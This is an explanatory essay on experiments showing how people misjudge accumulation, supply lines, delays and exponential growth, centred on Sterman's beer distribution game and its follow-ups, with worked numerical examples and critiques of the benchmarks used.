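# How people misjudge stocks, flows and delays: the laboratory evidence and what it suggests about AI delegation

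## Stocks, flows, feedback and delays

Many quantities that people manage build up or run down over time, such as goods in a warehouse, money in an account, and carbon dioxide in the air. Since the 1980s, psychologists and management researchers have run experiments in which people, often university students or executives, try to control such a quantity or predict how it will change. The systems look simple, but many subjects do badly, and their mistakes follow regular patterns. The work and decisions that people hand to AI systems also build up over time, so the experiments may be relevant to how well people keep track of them.

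### Stocks and flows

A *stock* is a quantity that can be measured at a single moment, such as the litres of water in a bathtub. A *flow* is a rate, measured over a period of time, that adds to the stock or drains it. Water from the tap is an inflow and water leaving through the plughole is an outflow, both in litres per minute. *Net flow* is inflow minus outflow.

The stock now equals the stock at the start plus everything that has come in since, minus everything that has gone out:

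$$S_T = S_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (I_t - O_t)$$

$S_0$ is the starting stock, and $I_t$ and $O_t$ are the inflow and outflow during period $t$. If the flows vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Suppose a tub holds 40 litres, the drain lets out a steady 5 litres a minute, and somebody slowly closes the tap.

| Minute | Inflow (litres) | Outflow (litres) | Net flow (litres) | Water at the end of the minute (litres) |
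|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | +7 | 47 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 52 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 55 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 56 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | −1 | 55 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 52 |

The inflow falls throughout, yet the water rises for four minutes. The tub is fullest at minute 4, when the tap runs at half its opening rate. The level starts to fall only when the inflow drops below the outflow. The tub holds 52 litres at the end of both minute 2 and minute 6, though the tap runs at 10 litres a minute in the first case and 2 in the second, so the current inflow alone is not enough to work out the level.

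The same arithmetic applies to the national debt, which Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) use as an example in *Why Don't Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?* The debt accumulates the government's yearly deficits, so a government that cuts its deficit from 500 billion to 300 billion still adds 300 billion to its debt that year.

### Delays, supply lines and feedback loops

A *delay* is the time between an action and its effect, or between a change and someone noticing it. In a shower, hot water has to travel along the pipe, so the temperature changes some time after you turn the tap. A shopkeeper who checks the shelves only on Fridays learns late that they are empty.

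The *supply line* is everything that someone has ordered or set in motion but not yet received. It is itself a stock, with new orders flowing in and deliveries flowing out. The management scholar John Sterman explains how to calculate the right size for it in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987). A retailer who wants 1,000 items a week from a supplier that takes six weeks to deliver needs to keep 6,000 on order. If the delivery time doubles, the retailer needs to keep twice as many on order.

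A *feedback loop* is a chain of causes through which an action changes the conditions of later actions. A *balancing* loop closes a gap. In Sterman's example, someone hammering a nail checks whether the head stands above the board, strikes it if it does, and repeats until it is flush. Each blow shrinks the gap that prompted it. A *reinforcing* loop pushes a change further in the same direction. Interest enlarges a savings balance, and the larger balance earns more interest.

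The carpenter's rule works because the nail moves at once. Sterman applies the same rule to a restaurant, where a diner who orders whenever he is still hungry will order again each time the waiter passes, until the first plate arrives. Similarly, a shop has 10 lamps and wants 20, deliveries take three weeks, and for simplicity nobody buys a lamp in the meantime. At the start of week 1 the shopkeeper sees a gap of 10 and orders 10. The gap is unchanged in weeks 2 and 3, so he orders 10 more each time. In week 4 the first delivery closes the gap and he stops, but 20 lamps are still on order, so he ends up with 40. If he had been selling lamps all along, he would now stop ordering until the surplus was gone, and could easily run short again. A balancing loop with a delay will swing back and forth unless whoever runs it counts what is already coming.

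### Where the research came from

The approach goes back to Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on automatic control and early computers before he joined its management school in 1956. Early on, he tried to work out why General Electric's household-appliance factories in Kentucky ran extra shifts in some years and laid off much of their workforce in others. He found that the company's own rules for hiring and managing inventory could produce such swings even when incoming orders held steady. His book *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) developed this into a method of writing a firm's stocks, flows, delays and decision rules as equations and then simulating them. The field later became known as system dynamics.

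MIT also produced the beer distribution game, a board game in which four players run the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory in a beer supply chain. It began as a teaching device for management students, and Sterman used it as an experiment. Psychologists had by then documented many errors in judgement and choice, but mostly in decisions whose outcomes did not affect later ones. Sterman wanted to study decisions that do affect later ones, as when a firm raises output and so lowers the price it will face next year.

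In Europe, the psychologists Berndt Brehmer, in Sweden, and Dietrich Dörner, in Germany, developed similar experiments. They put people in charge of computer simulations, or *microworlds*, of situations such as a forest fire or a small invented town. Brehmer called the subject dynamic decision making, in which a person makes a series of interdependent decisions while the situation changes both on its own and because of those decisions. Sterman fitted equations to the orders his players placed, while Dörner was more interested in how his subjects thought and where they went wrong. Dörner presented his results for general readers in *The Logic of Failure*.

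### Three errors that are easy to confuse

Sterman groups three different errors under the label "misperceptions of feedback". A person can make any one of them without the others, and an experiment that detects one often provides no evidence about the rest. The grouping therefore doesn't show that people are bad at systems in general.

**Misjudging accumulation.** Cronin and colleagues use the term *stock-flow failure* for the inability to infer how a stock behaves from its inflow and outflow. Someone who expects the water in the table above to fall from the first minute as the tap closes has made this error. A common form of it is the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock's path looks like the path of its flows. People make the error even in pencil-and-paper graph tasks that involve no delays or decisions.

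**Supply-line underweighting** means ignoring orders already placed, or counting only part of them. It can arise only where there is a delay. The shopkeeper with 40 lamps may be able to add and subtract, and he could probably have listed his orders if asked, but he left them out of his decision. Missing information can lead to the same glut even when nobody makes this mistake. Sterman finds it "not credible" that individual managers forget what they have on order, and points instead to markets such as commercial construction, where each firm knows its own projects but not its rivals', so nobody sees the whole supply line.

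**Failing to see one's own actions as the cause.** *Open-loop thinking* is explaining a result by outside events when one's own actions caused it. The shopkeeper does this if he blames his surplus on fickle customers. Most players of the beer game also blamed swings in customer demand, though demand had risen once and then stayed level. This error leads people to the wrong remedy. Sterman's players often thought they needed better demand forecasts, but a manager who ignores the supply line can still order too much even with a perfect forecast.

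The errors can reinforce one another. Neglecting the supply line produces the swings, and a player who blames the swings on customers has no reason to change how he orders, so more practice may teach him little. But this describes how the errors combine in one kind of task. Misreading a graph of flows doesn't show whether a student would also fail to count her orders, and a player who orders too much may understand very well how flows change a stock.

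### Exponential growth bias

A fourth error is *exponential growth bias*, the tendency to underestimate how fast a quantity grows when it multiplies by a constant factor. Such growth occurs when the net flow is proportional to the stock, as with interest on savings or the early spread of an infection. A bathtub with a steady net inflow does not fill this way. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski points out in *Exponentially counterintuitive* that running a bath for twice as long uses twice the water, and that much of daily life follows the same pattern. A person could therefore solve every bathtub problem and still badly misjudge how fast an epidemic will grow.

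In a classic experiment published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the first few values of an exponentially growing series and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later one. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, a follow-up by Timmers and Wagenaar, includes an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years. If the growth continues, the index will reach 22,026 five years later, whereas adding the last yearly increase, 93, each year gives only 613.

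However, people in the 1975 experiment did not quite extrapolate in a straight line. Timmers and Wagenaar describe the responses with a model in which the true yearly multiplier is $e^{b}$ and the subject uses $\alpha e^{\beta b}$ instead. Perfect extrapolation would give $\alpha = \beta = 1$. For most subjects $\beta$ was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs, so their answers barely depended on the growth rate. In the series above, where the index multiplies by about 2.7 each year, a subject with $\beta = 0.20$ and $\alpha = 1$ would multiply by 1.22 and predict about 400. Subjects differed mostly in $\alpha$, the allowance each made for large numbers regardless of the growth they had seen.

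The bias is smaller for falling series. Timmers and Wagenaar inverted the series, so that students in Utrecht extrapolated a falling quantity, as when population growth is expressed as the land left per person. The median $\beta$ rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the subjects answered about correctly. A falling series has already made most of its drop before the subject has to guess, and it cannot go below zero, so there is less room for error.

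Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue the trend in scatterplots. People extended straight-line trends precisely and with little bias, but they underestimated exponential trends when the data were noisy. Their errors with exponential growth therefore do not come from a general difficulty with reading graphs or extrapolating.

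### What counts as a correct answer

To call an answer a misperception one needs a right answer to compare it with, and how firm that is depends on the experiment.

The correct answer is clearest in the accumulation tasks, where the flows determine it. *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems* (Cronin and Gonzalez, 2007) describes the department store task, in which subjects see a graph of how many people enter and leave a store in each of 30 minutes. Among other things, they must say when the most people are in the store. They can do this without adding up the flows minute by minute. More people enter than leave until the two curves cross, and more leave than enter afterwards, so the store is fullest at the crossing, however many people were inside at the start. Finding when the store is emptiest also requires comparing the areas between the curves before and after the crossing.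 Researchers dispute how much of the failure comes from subjects misreading the question, but nobody disputes the answer.

There is no such certainty in management games. Sterman could not calculate the best possible play in the beer game because the equations are too complex to solve. Instead, he simulated the game using a plausible ordering rule, tried a range of values for its four settings, and took the lowest total cost he found as his benchmark. This benchmark may make the players look better than they were, since another strategy might cost less. It may also make them look worse, because although the rule used only information that a player has, Sterman chose its settings by simulating the game the players faced, and no player could know in advance which settings would suit it. A small shortfall against this benchmark would mean little, so the argument depends on the size of the gap.

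Open-loop thinking has a better test, because the experimenter controls the outside events. If customers' orders rose once and then stayed level, the record shows that a player who remembers them as rising and falling is wrong. The experimenter can also test what caused the swings by rerunning the simulation with the same customer orders but a different ordering rule, and checking whether the swings shrink.

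The benchmark for exponential growth is a formula that assumes the growth continues. Timmers and Wagenaar built this assumption into their question by asking what would happen if nothing stopped the trend. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) notes that most or all real cases reach some limit, so a logistic curve, which climbs steeply and then levels off, may be a more suitable long-run model. A low forecast could therefore be reasonable, but this reasoning does not apply to estimates of growth that has already happened. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the five days up to 21 March 2020. Their average guesses rose in an almost straight line. Compared with the recorded counts, the guesses were too high for the first three days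 and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

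## The beer distribution game

New business students at MIT have played the beer distribution game for decades. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Beer Game* (2013), the game dates from the late 1950s, and about 400 incoming students played it in a hotel ballroom in August 2013, the 25th year in a row that Sterman had run it. For his experiment, Sterman collected records of sessions over four years, which provided the best-known evidence that people ignore what they already have on order.

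### How a game runs

Each team of four runs one brewery's supply chain. The retailer sells to customers and orders from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory, which brews the beer. Pennies on a board stand for cases of beer, and paper slips carry the orders. Every simulated week, each player does the same three things:

1. Take in the beer that has just arrived and add it to inventory.
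2. Read the order from the next player down the chain and ship as much of it as inventory allows. Anything left over becomes backlog, which the player still owes and must ship later.
3. Write a new order to the supplier.

The third step is the only decision in the game. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. The retailer, wholesaler and distributor therefore wait at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for the beer it brews and has unlimited capacity.

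Each case in inventory costs $0.50 a week, and each case of backlog costs $1.00. Players try to minimise their team's total cost. In Sterman's sessions, each player put $1 into a pot, and the team with the lowest cost won it all.

The game starts in balance. Every player holds 12 cases, every stage of the delivery pipeline holds 4 cases, and customers buy 4 cases a week. In week 5 customer demand rises to 8 cases a week and stays there until the end, but nobody tells the players. The retailer draws the customers' orders from a deck of cards and discards each card face down, while the others see only the orders from their own customer. Players may not talk to one another, although they sit side by side and can see roughly how many pennies their neighbours have. Sterman announced a game of 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36 so that players would not run down their stock in time for the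 end.

### What the players did

When customers started buying more, the retailer's inventory fell, and then the wholesaler's, the distributor's and the factory's. Players ordered more as their stock shrank. Little arrived for several weeks, so they ordered still more, and their backlogs reached an average maximum of 35 cases, usually between weeks 20 and 25. When the beer then arrived all at once, inventories climbed to an average peak of 40 cases and orders collapsed. The full swing took about 21 weeks, though customer demand had changed only once.

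The swings also grew from the retailer to the factory. Sterman reports these averages for the 11 games that he analysed:

| | Peak order (cases a week) | Variance of orders | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | $380 | $54 |
| Whole team | | | $2,028 | $204 |

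This growth in variability from the customer to the factory is called the *bullwhip effect*. Customers raised their orders by 4 cases a week, and the average factory raised its orders by 28, seven times as much.

Those 11 games, with 44 players, were selected from 48. Players kept their records by hand, and Sterman used a computer model of the game to check each set for consistency. He threw out any game in which one of the four players had been wrong by more than a few cases a week for more than a few weeks. Discarding three-quarters of the sample could mislead if careful book-keepers order differently from everyone else. Sterman found a slight tendency for the games with the wildest swings and the highest costs to contain the most errors, so players probably did worse overall than the remaining games suggest. That comparison relies partly on the faulty records, but later researchers ran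 the game on computers, which do the book-keeping, and found the same pattern.

The other weak point is that the benchmark Sterman found by simulation relies on hindsight. With the best-performing settings, the ordering rule never revises its forecast of demand. If the forecast starts at the opening 4 cases, then under the rule a player with a four-week delay aims to keep a total of 32 cases in stock and on order, and the factory aims for 24. At the new demand of 8 cases a week, those totals are exactly four weeks' and three weeks' supply, so the benchmark team behaves as if it had known the new demand from the start.

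Players can copy each incoming order without hindsight, so this strategy offers another benchmark. If all four players did only this for 36 weeks, they would end up with a combined backlog of 24 cases that they never cleared. By the costs and delays above, the team would still pay only about $790, or some 40% of what Sterman's teams paid on average. The tenfold gap exaggerates how badly people played, but they did much worse than they would have by copying.

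### Sterman's ordering rule

Sterman assumed that players could not work out the best order and would use a rule of thumb. They would start from what they expected their customer to order, and then adjust up or down if they had too little or too much. He wrote the rule as

$$O_t = \max\{0,\; \hat{L}_t + \alpha\,(S' - S_t - \beta\, SL_t)\}$$

$$\hat{L}_t = \theta L_{t-1} + (1-\theta)\,\hat{L}_{t-1}$$

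The symbols have these meanings:

- $O_t$ is the order that the player places in week $t$. It cannot be negative, hence the maximum with zero.
- $L_t$ is the order that the player receives from the customer, and $\hat{L}_t$ is the player's forecast of it. The number $\theta$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly new orders change the forecast.
- $S_t$ is inventory minus any backlog.
- $SL_t$ is the supply line, which includes orders on their way to the supplier, orders in the supplier's backlog and beer in transit.
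- $\alpha$ is the share of any shortfall that the player tries to make up each week.
- $\beta$ is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account.
- $S'$ is the target. It equals $S^* + \beta\, SL^*$, where $S^*$ is the inventory that the player wants and $SL^*$ is the supply line that the player wants.

The most important parameter here is $\beta$, the weight a player gives to cases on order relative to cases in the warehouse. A player with $\beta = 1$ counts them equally, while one with $\beta = 0$ forgets an order until it arrives, like a restaurant diner who orders again each time the waiter passes. Sterman also gives the example of a cook who turns off an electric hob when the food is done and then overcooks it, because the ring still holds heat that will go into the pan.

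### One case by hand

An example with a single manager shows the effect of $\beta$. Orders arrive after three weeks, as they do for the factory, and the supplier never runs out. The manager wants 12 cases in stock and has 12. Deliveries of 4 cases are due in each of the next three weeks. In week 1, demand rises from 4 to 8 cases a week and stays there. The manager uses current demand as the forecast and corrects half of any gap each week, so $\alpha = 0.5$.

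The manager who ignores the supply line orders demand plus half of the inventory gap:

$$O_t = 8 + 0.5\,(12 - S_t)$$

In week 1, 4 cases arrive and 8 leave, so stock falls to 8 and the order is $8 + 0.5 \times 4 = 10$. The manager who counts the supply line also corrects half of the gap there. With a three-week delay, there should be two weeks' demand, or 16 cases, outstanding just before each new order:

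$$O_t = 8 + 0.5\,(12 - S_t) + 0.5\,(16 - SL_t)$$

In week 1 only 8 cases are outstanding, so this order is $8 + 2 + 4 = 14$. The table covers both managers, with inventory measured after the week's sales and the supply line just before the new order is placed.

| Week | Stock (ignoring) | On order (ignoring) | New order (ignoring) | Stock (counting) | On order (counting) | New order (counting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
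| 1 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 | 4 | 18 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 25 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 26 | 13 | 6 | 20.5 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 6 | 27 | 11 | 9 | 18.3 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 12 | 24 | 8 | 10.5 | 17.1 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 17 | 19 | 5.5 | 11.3 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 20 | 13.5 | 4 | 11.6 | 16.3 | 8.0 |
| 9 | 20 | 9.5 | 4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 8.0 |

Stock falls to 0 in week 3 for both managers, since nothing ordered after the rise in demand can arrive before week 4. By week 6 the manager who ignores the supply line has the 12 cases he wants and thinks the problem is over. But he has 24 cases on order when he needs only 16, so his stock climbs to 20. He then cuts his orders too far, and his stock drops to 6 in week 14 and rises above 16 again in week 19, all without any further change in demand. The other manager's stock gradually returns to 12 and never exceeds it.

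A manager who counts the supply line can still place large orders. Both managers' largest order is 14 cases, but the one who counts the supply line places it in the first week, when the line is half empty, and then orders less while the shelves are still emptying.

### How much of the supply line players counted

Sterman estimated $\theta$, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $S'$ for each player by finding the values that best reproduced that player's orders. On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. When he simulated the games with each player replaced by their fitted rule, costs were about 5% lower than in the real games, mainly because the rule did not change orders erratically from week to week as people did.

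The mean $\beta$ was 0.34, while the best value is 1. Four of the 44 players had no identifiable value. Of the other 40, nine had an estimate of zero, and only five counted more than two-thirds of the supply line.

Two of the factories show how much it matters whether a player counts the supply line. The factory player at the Grizzly brewery (teams chose their own names) had $\alpha = 0.65$ and $\beta = 0$, which means the player ignored the supply line. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later held 69 cases that it could not sell. At the Suds brewery, the distributor's orders reached 50 cases, but the factory player had $\alpha = 0.35$ and $\beta = 1.05$, and the factory's orders swung only 85% as far as the distributor's. A player who counts the supply line can therefore reduce a swing that started elsewhere.

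Sterman also estimated that players wanted a supply line of 8.4 cases. He gives the ordering delay as three weeks in one passage and at least four in another. At the opening demand of 4 cases a week, a player would need 12 cases on order for the first delay and at least 16 for the second, so 8.4 is too few either way. This figure is much less reliable than the estimates of $\beta$, because it comes from a regression across players that accounted for only 9% of the differences between them.

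*Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification* pools the data from all players in 25 beer games into one estimate and finds that the supply line had no significant effect on orders outside the factory role. This is even stronger evidence than Sterman's that players neglect the supply line. It also contradicts his assumption that players respond in proportion to a shortfall. Players with a large backlog raised their orders only up to a maximum, which makes panic a less likely cause of the swings.

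### Blaming the customers

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose from 4 cases to a peak between 12 and 40, then fell to between 0 and 12. Factory players and distributors drew the biggest waves. Many players were shocked when they saw the actual order cards, and some refused to believe them.

Sterman takes this as evidence of open-loop thinking, but the drawings don't quite show this for every role. A factory player sees only the distributor's orders, which did rise and collapse, so it was reasonable, though mistaken, to guess that customer demand had done the same. The players' explanations are stronger evidence. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused any of the trouble, although everyone except the factory player was sending widely varying orders to a supplier.

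### When everyone knows the demand

Operations researchers have described four reasons why a bullwhip effect can occur without anyone making a mistake. A sensible firm's orders might vary more than the orders it receives because it orders in large batches, stocks up when prices are low, exaggerates its orders when it expects a supplier to ration goods, or revises its forecast when demand changes. The beer game rules out the first three, because ordering is free, prices never change and each supplier has one customer. But Sterman's players faced an unexplained change in demand, so some of their extra ordering may have been a sensible response to a revised forecast.

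Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed that reason too. They had 44 undergraduate business students at the University of Minnesota play in 11 teams, on computers, for 48 weeks. The researchers told everyone that weekly demand would be a whole number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, and left this on the board throughout. They also replaced the winner-takes-all pot with a payment of $5 plus a bonus of up to $20 that grew as a team's costs fell, so that even a losing team had an incentive to keep trying.

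When the distribution of demand is known and stable, the best policy is to keep the total of stock and outstanding orders fixed. Once the opening stock has adjusted, this means passing on each incoming order unchanged, so the variance of orders should be about 6.7 at every stage, the same as the variance of demand. (Croson and Donohue give 5.33, which would be right if demand could also take fractional values.) The average variance was actually 10.7 for retailers, 18.6 for wholesalers, 47.8 for distributors and 58.0 for factories. Variance increased at 82% of the 33 links between neighbouring players, compared with about half expected by chance.

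Croson and Donohue estimated how each player's order responded to inventory and to outstanding orders, without Sterman's assumptions about targets and forecasts. An extra case in inventory reduced the average player's order by 0.24 of a case, while an extra case on order reduced it by only 0.03. Ideally both would be 1. All 44 players gave less weight to outstanding orders than to inventory.

They compared these results with those in Sterman's 1989 article, and the figures they took from it agree with his 1987 working paper. They report that variance grew by factors of 1.77, 1.96 and 1.60 from one role to the next, as in the table above, and that the average weights were 0.26 on inventory and 0.0884 (0.26 × 0.34) on the supply line. The abstracts of the two versions also make the same main claims. Neglect of the supply line was at least as severe in the Minnesota experiment, so uncertainty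 about demand cannot have caused it.

Students may lack experience of managing stock, so Croson and Donohue ran a less formal version of the game with five teams from a professional association of logistics managers. They dropped one team, which did worst of the five, because its distributor and factory were colluding. Of the 16 remaining managers, 15 underweighted the supply line. The variance of orders grew less from stage to stage than it had among students, and the evidence that it grew at all was borderline. The managers were unpaid and had chosen to attend, and many already knew the game, so the smaller growth in variance could reflect their work experience or their familiarity with the game.

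In another session, 44 more students saw a chart of everyone's inventory, updated each week. The variance of orders fell by 52% for distributors and 37% for factories, but by less than 10% for retailers and wholesalers. Players still neglected the supply line as much as before, with 42 of the 44 underweighting it. Croson and Donohue suggest that the chart helped distributors and factories anticipate their customers' needs.

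### Distrust of partners

A player who expects teammates to order wildly may have good reason to order more than customers need. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue, Sterman and a colleague call this *coordination risk*, the danger of depending on people whose decisions one cannot predict. They ran four experiments with 40 students each and made the task about as easy as it can be. Customers bought 4 cases every week, and the researchers announced this, showed it on every screen and used a quiz to check that everybody understood it. Each player started with no inventory and just enough beer on the way, so a team whose members all ordered 4 cases every week would have paid nothing.

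No team in the baseline experiment stayed close to that. Excluding two teams that the researchers treated as outliers, factory players' largest orders averaged 215 cases, and one ordered 500. Variability increased at 79% of the links. The median weight players gave the supply line was 0.08.

In a questionnaire afterwards, several players wrote that they knew 4 cases was the right order but did not trust their teammates to know it or act on it. They wanted a few spare cases for safety, which they could get only by ordering more than 4 for a while. The extra orders pushed the supplier into backlog and could set off the cycle.

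The other experiments reduced this risk in different ways. In one, the researchers publicly explained the best policy, which was to keep 16 cases in stock and on order, or 12 for the factory. In another, they gave the same explanation and teamed each person with three computer players that followed the policy. In the last, they explained nothing but gave everyone 12 cases at the start as a cushion. The final column below shows the median share of the supply line that players counted, with the figure from Sterman's 1989 article for comparison.

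| Experiment | Customer demand | Teammates | Median $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sterman | Unknown, rises from 4 to 8 | People | 0.30 |
| Baseline | Known, always 4 | People | 0.08 |
| Best policy explained | Known, always 4 | People | 0.10 |
| Best policy explained, computer teammates | Known, always 4 | Computers | 0.14 |
| 12 cases at the start | Known, always 4 | People | 0.24 |

Explaining the policy cut the median standard deviation of orders from 15.7 to 5.4. With computer teammates it was 1.7, compared with 3.9 for retailers in the baseline, the fairest comparison because they also received a constant order of 4. The cushion of 12 cases also reduced the swings and costs. Distrust, or not knowing what others will do, therefore explains a good part of the size of the swings.

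Distrust of teammates does not explain the low values of $\beta$ as well. A player who wants a reserve against unreliable teammates should aim for a higher stock, which in Sterman's rule means a higher target, $S'$, but still has no reason to ignore the cases already on order. Late deliveries don't justify ignoring them either, because a supplier who runs out still owes the beer and ships it later. Players also did not seem to want a large reserve. The median target in the baseline was about 4 cases, which cannot by itself account for factory orders in the hundreds. More likely, distrust started the swings and neglect of the supply line made them grow.

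The evidence is weaker for the players with computer teammates. Eight of the 35 people left after outliers were excluded ordered exactly 4 cases every week. The method cannot estimate $\beta$ for someone whose orders never vary, so the median of 0.14 leaves out the people who played perfectly. The estimates for the rest were also imprecise, with a typical confidence interval half as wide as the range from 0 to 1. Underweighting probably persisted among those who made mistakes, but some people made none when they knew the rule and could rely on everyone else.

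### Training, talking and practice

If players both neglect the supply line and don't know what their teammates will do, fixing one problem might not be enough. Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, tested this with 192 people in 48 teams, mostly business undergraduates at Penn State. Demand was uniformly distributed between 0 and 8, as in Croson and Donohue's game, and all players knew this. The screen also showed each player their total on order, so they didn't have to keep track of it themselves.

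Some teams had no training before the real game. Others played 20 practice weeks in the roles they would later have, and still others practised as central planners, walking along a row of four computers to place the orders for all four roles. Everyone then had ten minutes to think about strategy. Teammates could talk to each other in half of the groups and thought alone in the rest.

The bullwhip effect persisted even when players could see the supply line on the screen, which suggests that difficulty adding up their outstanding orders does not cause it. Neither training alone nor talking alone removed it. Variability fell markedly only when teammates had practised as central planners and could then talk. Three of the seven teams in that group came close to an unusually good strategy. The retailer keeps a reserve and absorbs all the variation in demand, while the other three players run their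 stock down to nothing and then order 4 cases every week. A player has to understand the whole chain to think of this, and the team has to agree on it for it to work. Seven teams is a small sample, but it seems unlikely that three of them found this plan by accident.

Wu and Katok gave people at most 20 weeks of practice. Fu and Gonzalez, in *Learning in Dynamic Decision Making* (2006), gave their participants far more. Twenty people from Carnegie Mellon University each played 20 games of 52 weeks, making 1,040 ordering decisions per person. They always played the distributor, while computers ran the other three roles and passed on the orders they received. Before starting, each person repeated a short training game until they could keep costs low. Demand went from 4 to 8, back to 4, down to 2 and back to 4, and the timing of each change shifted by up to two weeks from game to game.

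The players' average cost fell from 372 in the first game to 153 in the eleventh and 91 in the twentieth. Fu and Gonzalez asked half of the players to think aloud during those three games and counted what they mentioned. In the first game, players talked mostly about their own inventory and the latest order from the wholesaler, and mentioned the supply line about twice on average. By the twentieth, they mentioned it more than six times and planned ahead far more often.

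In another experiment, Fu and Gonzalez removed everything from the screen except the player's own inventory, the supply line and the orders reaching the player and the retailer. Twenty new players had an average cost of 218 in their first game, compared with 372 for the earlier group, but by the twentieth game the two groups were about equal. Irrelevant information had apparently distracted the beginners in the earlier group, who learned to ignore it through practice alone.

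Fu and Gonzalez present this as evidence against Sterman, who they say believes that people lack the mental equipment to understand such systems. In his 1987 paper, Sterman claims only that further experience may not lead "rapidly" to a better understanding, which is consistent with people needing several games to improve. The improvement also may not reflect a better understanding of delays, because demand rose and fell in the same sequence in every game and players could have learned to expect the next fall. One of the remarks that Fu and Gonzalez counted as planning was that demand was going to rise in a few weeks. The players' growing attention to the supply line suggests that they learned more than the sequence, but only a game with a new pattern of demand could test this.

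The conditions for learning were also unusually good, because the teammates were predictable, each game gave a clear score, and the next one began straight away. In one experiment, players saw as many swings as a brewery manager who faced one a year would see in two decades.

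## Other simulated-management experiments: investment, markets, fisheries and cities

Each player in the beer game depends on three other people, and distrust of them accounts for a good part of the swings. In the experiments below, one person runs the whole system, or a whole firm against a computer rival, and most players still overshot. In most of these systems, a player's decisions also change the demand or growth that the player is responding to, and many players made no allowance for this. The beer game partly hides this mistake because its customers order the same amount whatever the players do.

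### Investing for a whole economy

Sterman (1989), in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, gave 49 people a computer game in which each managed all of an economy's producers of capital goods, such as machinery. The players included MIT students (many with a background in economics or control theory), professional economists and scientists, and business executives who had made real investment decisions. Several were company presidents or chief executives.

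The capital sector starts with capacity to make 500 units in each two-year period. Consumer-goods firms order 450, and the other 50 go to the capital sector itself to replace the tenth of its stock that wears out each period. Each period, the player decides only how much new capital to order for the sector. In the third period, the consumer-goods firms raise their orders to 500 without warning and keep them there until the game ends after 36 periods. The screen shows every other quantity in the system and its history. The score is the average gap between the production needed to fill all outstanding orders and the capacity available, so lower is better.

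Capacity must rise until it covers the consumer-goods firms' orders and its own replacement. If $K$ is the new capacity, then $K = 500 + 0.1K$, so the player needs about 556 units. Reaching that level is difficult because the player's orders join the same queue as everybody else's. Just after demand rises, the sector has 550 units to make and can make only 500. Suppose the player orders 100 units, 50 for replacement and 50 to close the gap. In the next period the sector has to make 500 units for the consumer-goods firms, 100 for itself and the 50 left over, or 650 in total. Its capacity has meanwhile fallen to about 495 because some of its replacement machines have not been delivered. The gap has grown from 50 units to about 155, and a player who tries to close it at once will make the next gap even larger.

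The best possible response scores 19, where lower is better, and restores balance within five periods. Players averaged 591, or 432 without one player who scored more than 8,000. The best player scored 78. One typical player ordered 150 units in year 4 and 500 in year 10. Capacity climbed past 1,600 units, about three times what the economy needed. The player then ordered nothing and waited 24 years for the surplus to wear out.

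The optimum assumes that the consumer-goods firms will keep ordering 500 units, which no player could know at first. But the judgement that people played badly doesn't depend on the optimum. Demand held steady for more than 60 simulated years after the single increase, and only four of the 49 players brought the system back to balance in that time.

Sterman fitted an ordering rule much like the one he used for the beer game:

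$$O_t = \max\{0,\; W_t + \alpha_K\,(K^*_t - K_t) + \alpha_{SL}\,(SL^*_t - SL_t)\}$$

Here $W_t$ is the capital that wears out in period $t$, $K_t$ is the capital stock, and the starred quantities are the levels the player wants. The supply line, $SL_t$, now has its own correction rate, $\alpha_{SL}$, alongside the rate for capital, $\alpha_K$. The rule accounted for 85% of the variation in all players' orders taken together. On average, $\alpha_K$ was 0.55 and $\alpha_{SL}$ was 0.40.

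For 27 of the 49 players, the estimated weight on the supply line was either zero or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Sterman concludes that a majority ignored the supply line, which goes a little too far, since the estimate for a player who gave it a small weight could easily be uncertain after 36 decisions. The scores are better evidence that the weight matters. Players who corrected the capital gap more aggressively, and those who gave less weight to the supply line, tended to score worse. These two factors accounted for 43% of the variation in the logged scores.

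Neglect of the supply line was only part of the problem. In simulation, the rule with the average player's settings produced the same large cycles that people did. Sterman then cut the link from the player's orders to total demand and delivery times, which put the player in the position of one small firm in a large industry. With the same settings, capacity now rose smoothly to its new level and stayed there. The average player's rule would therefore have served a single small firm well, but it failed in the game because the player's own orders affected total demand and delivery times.

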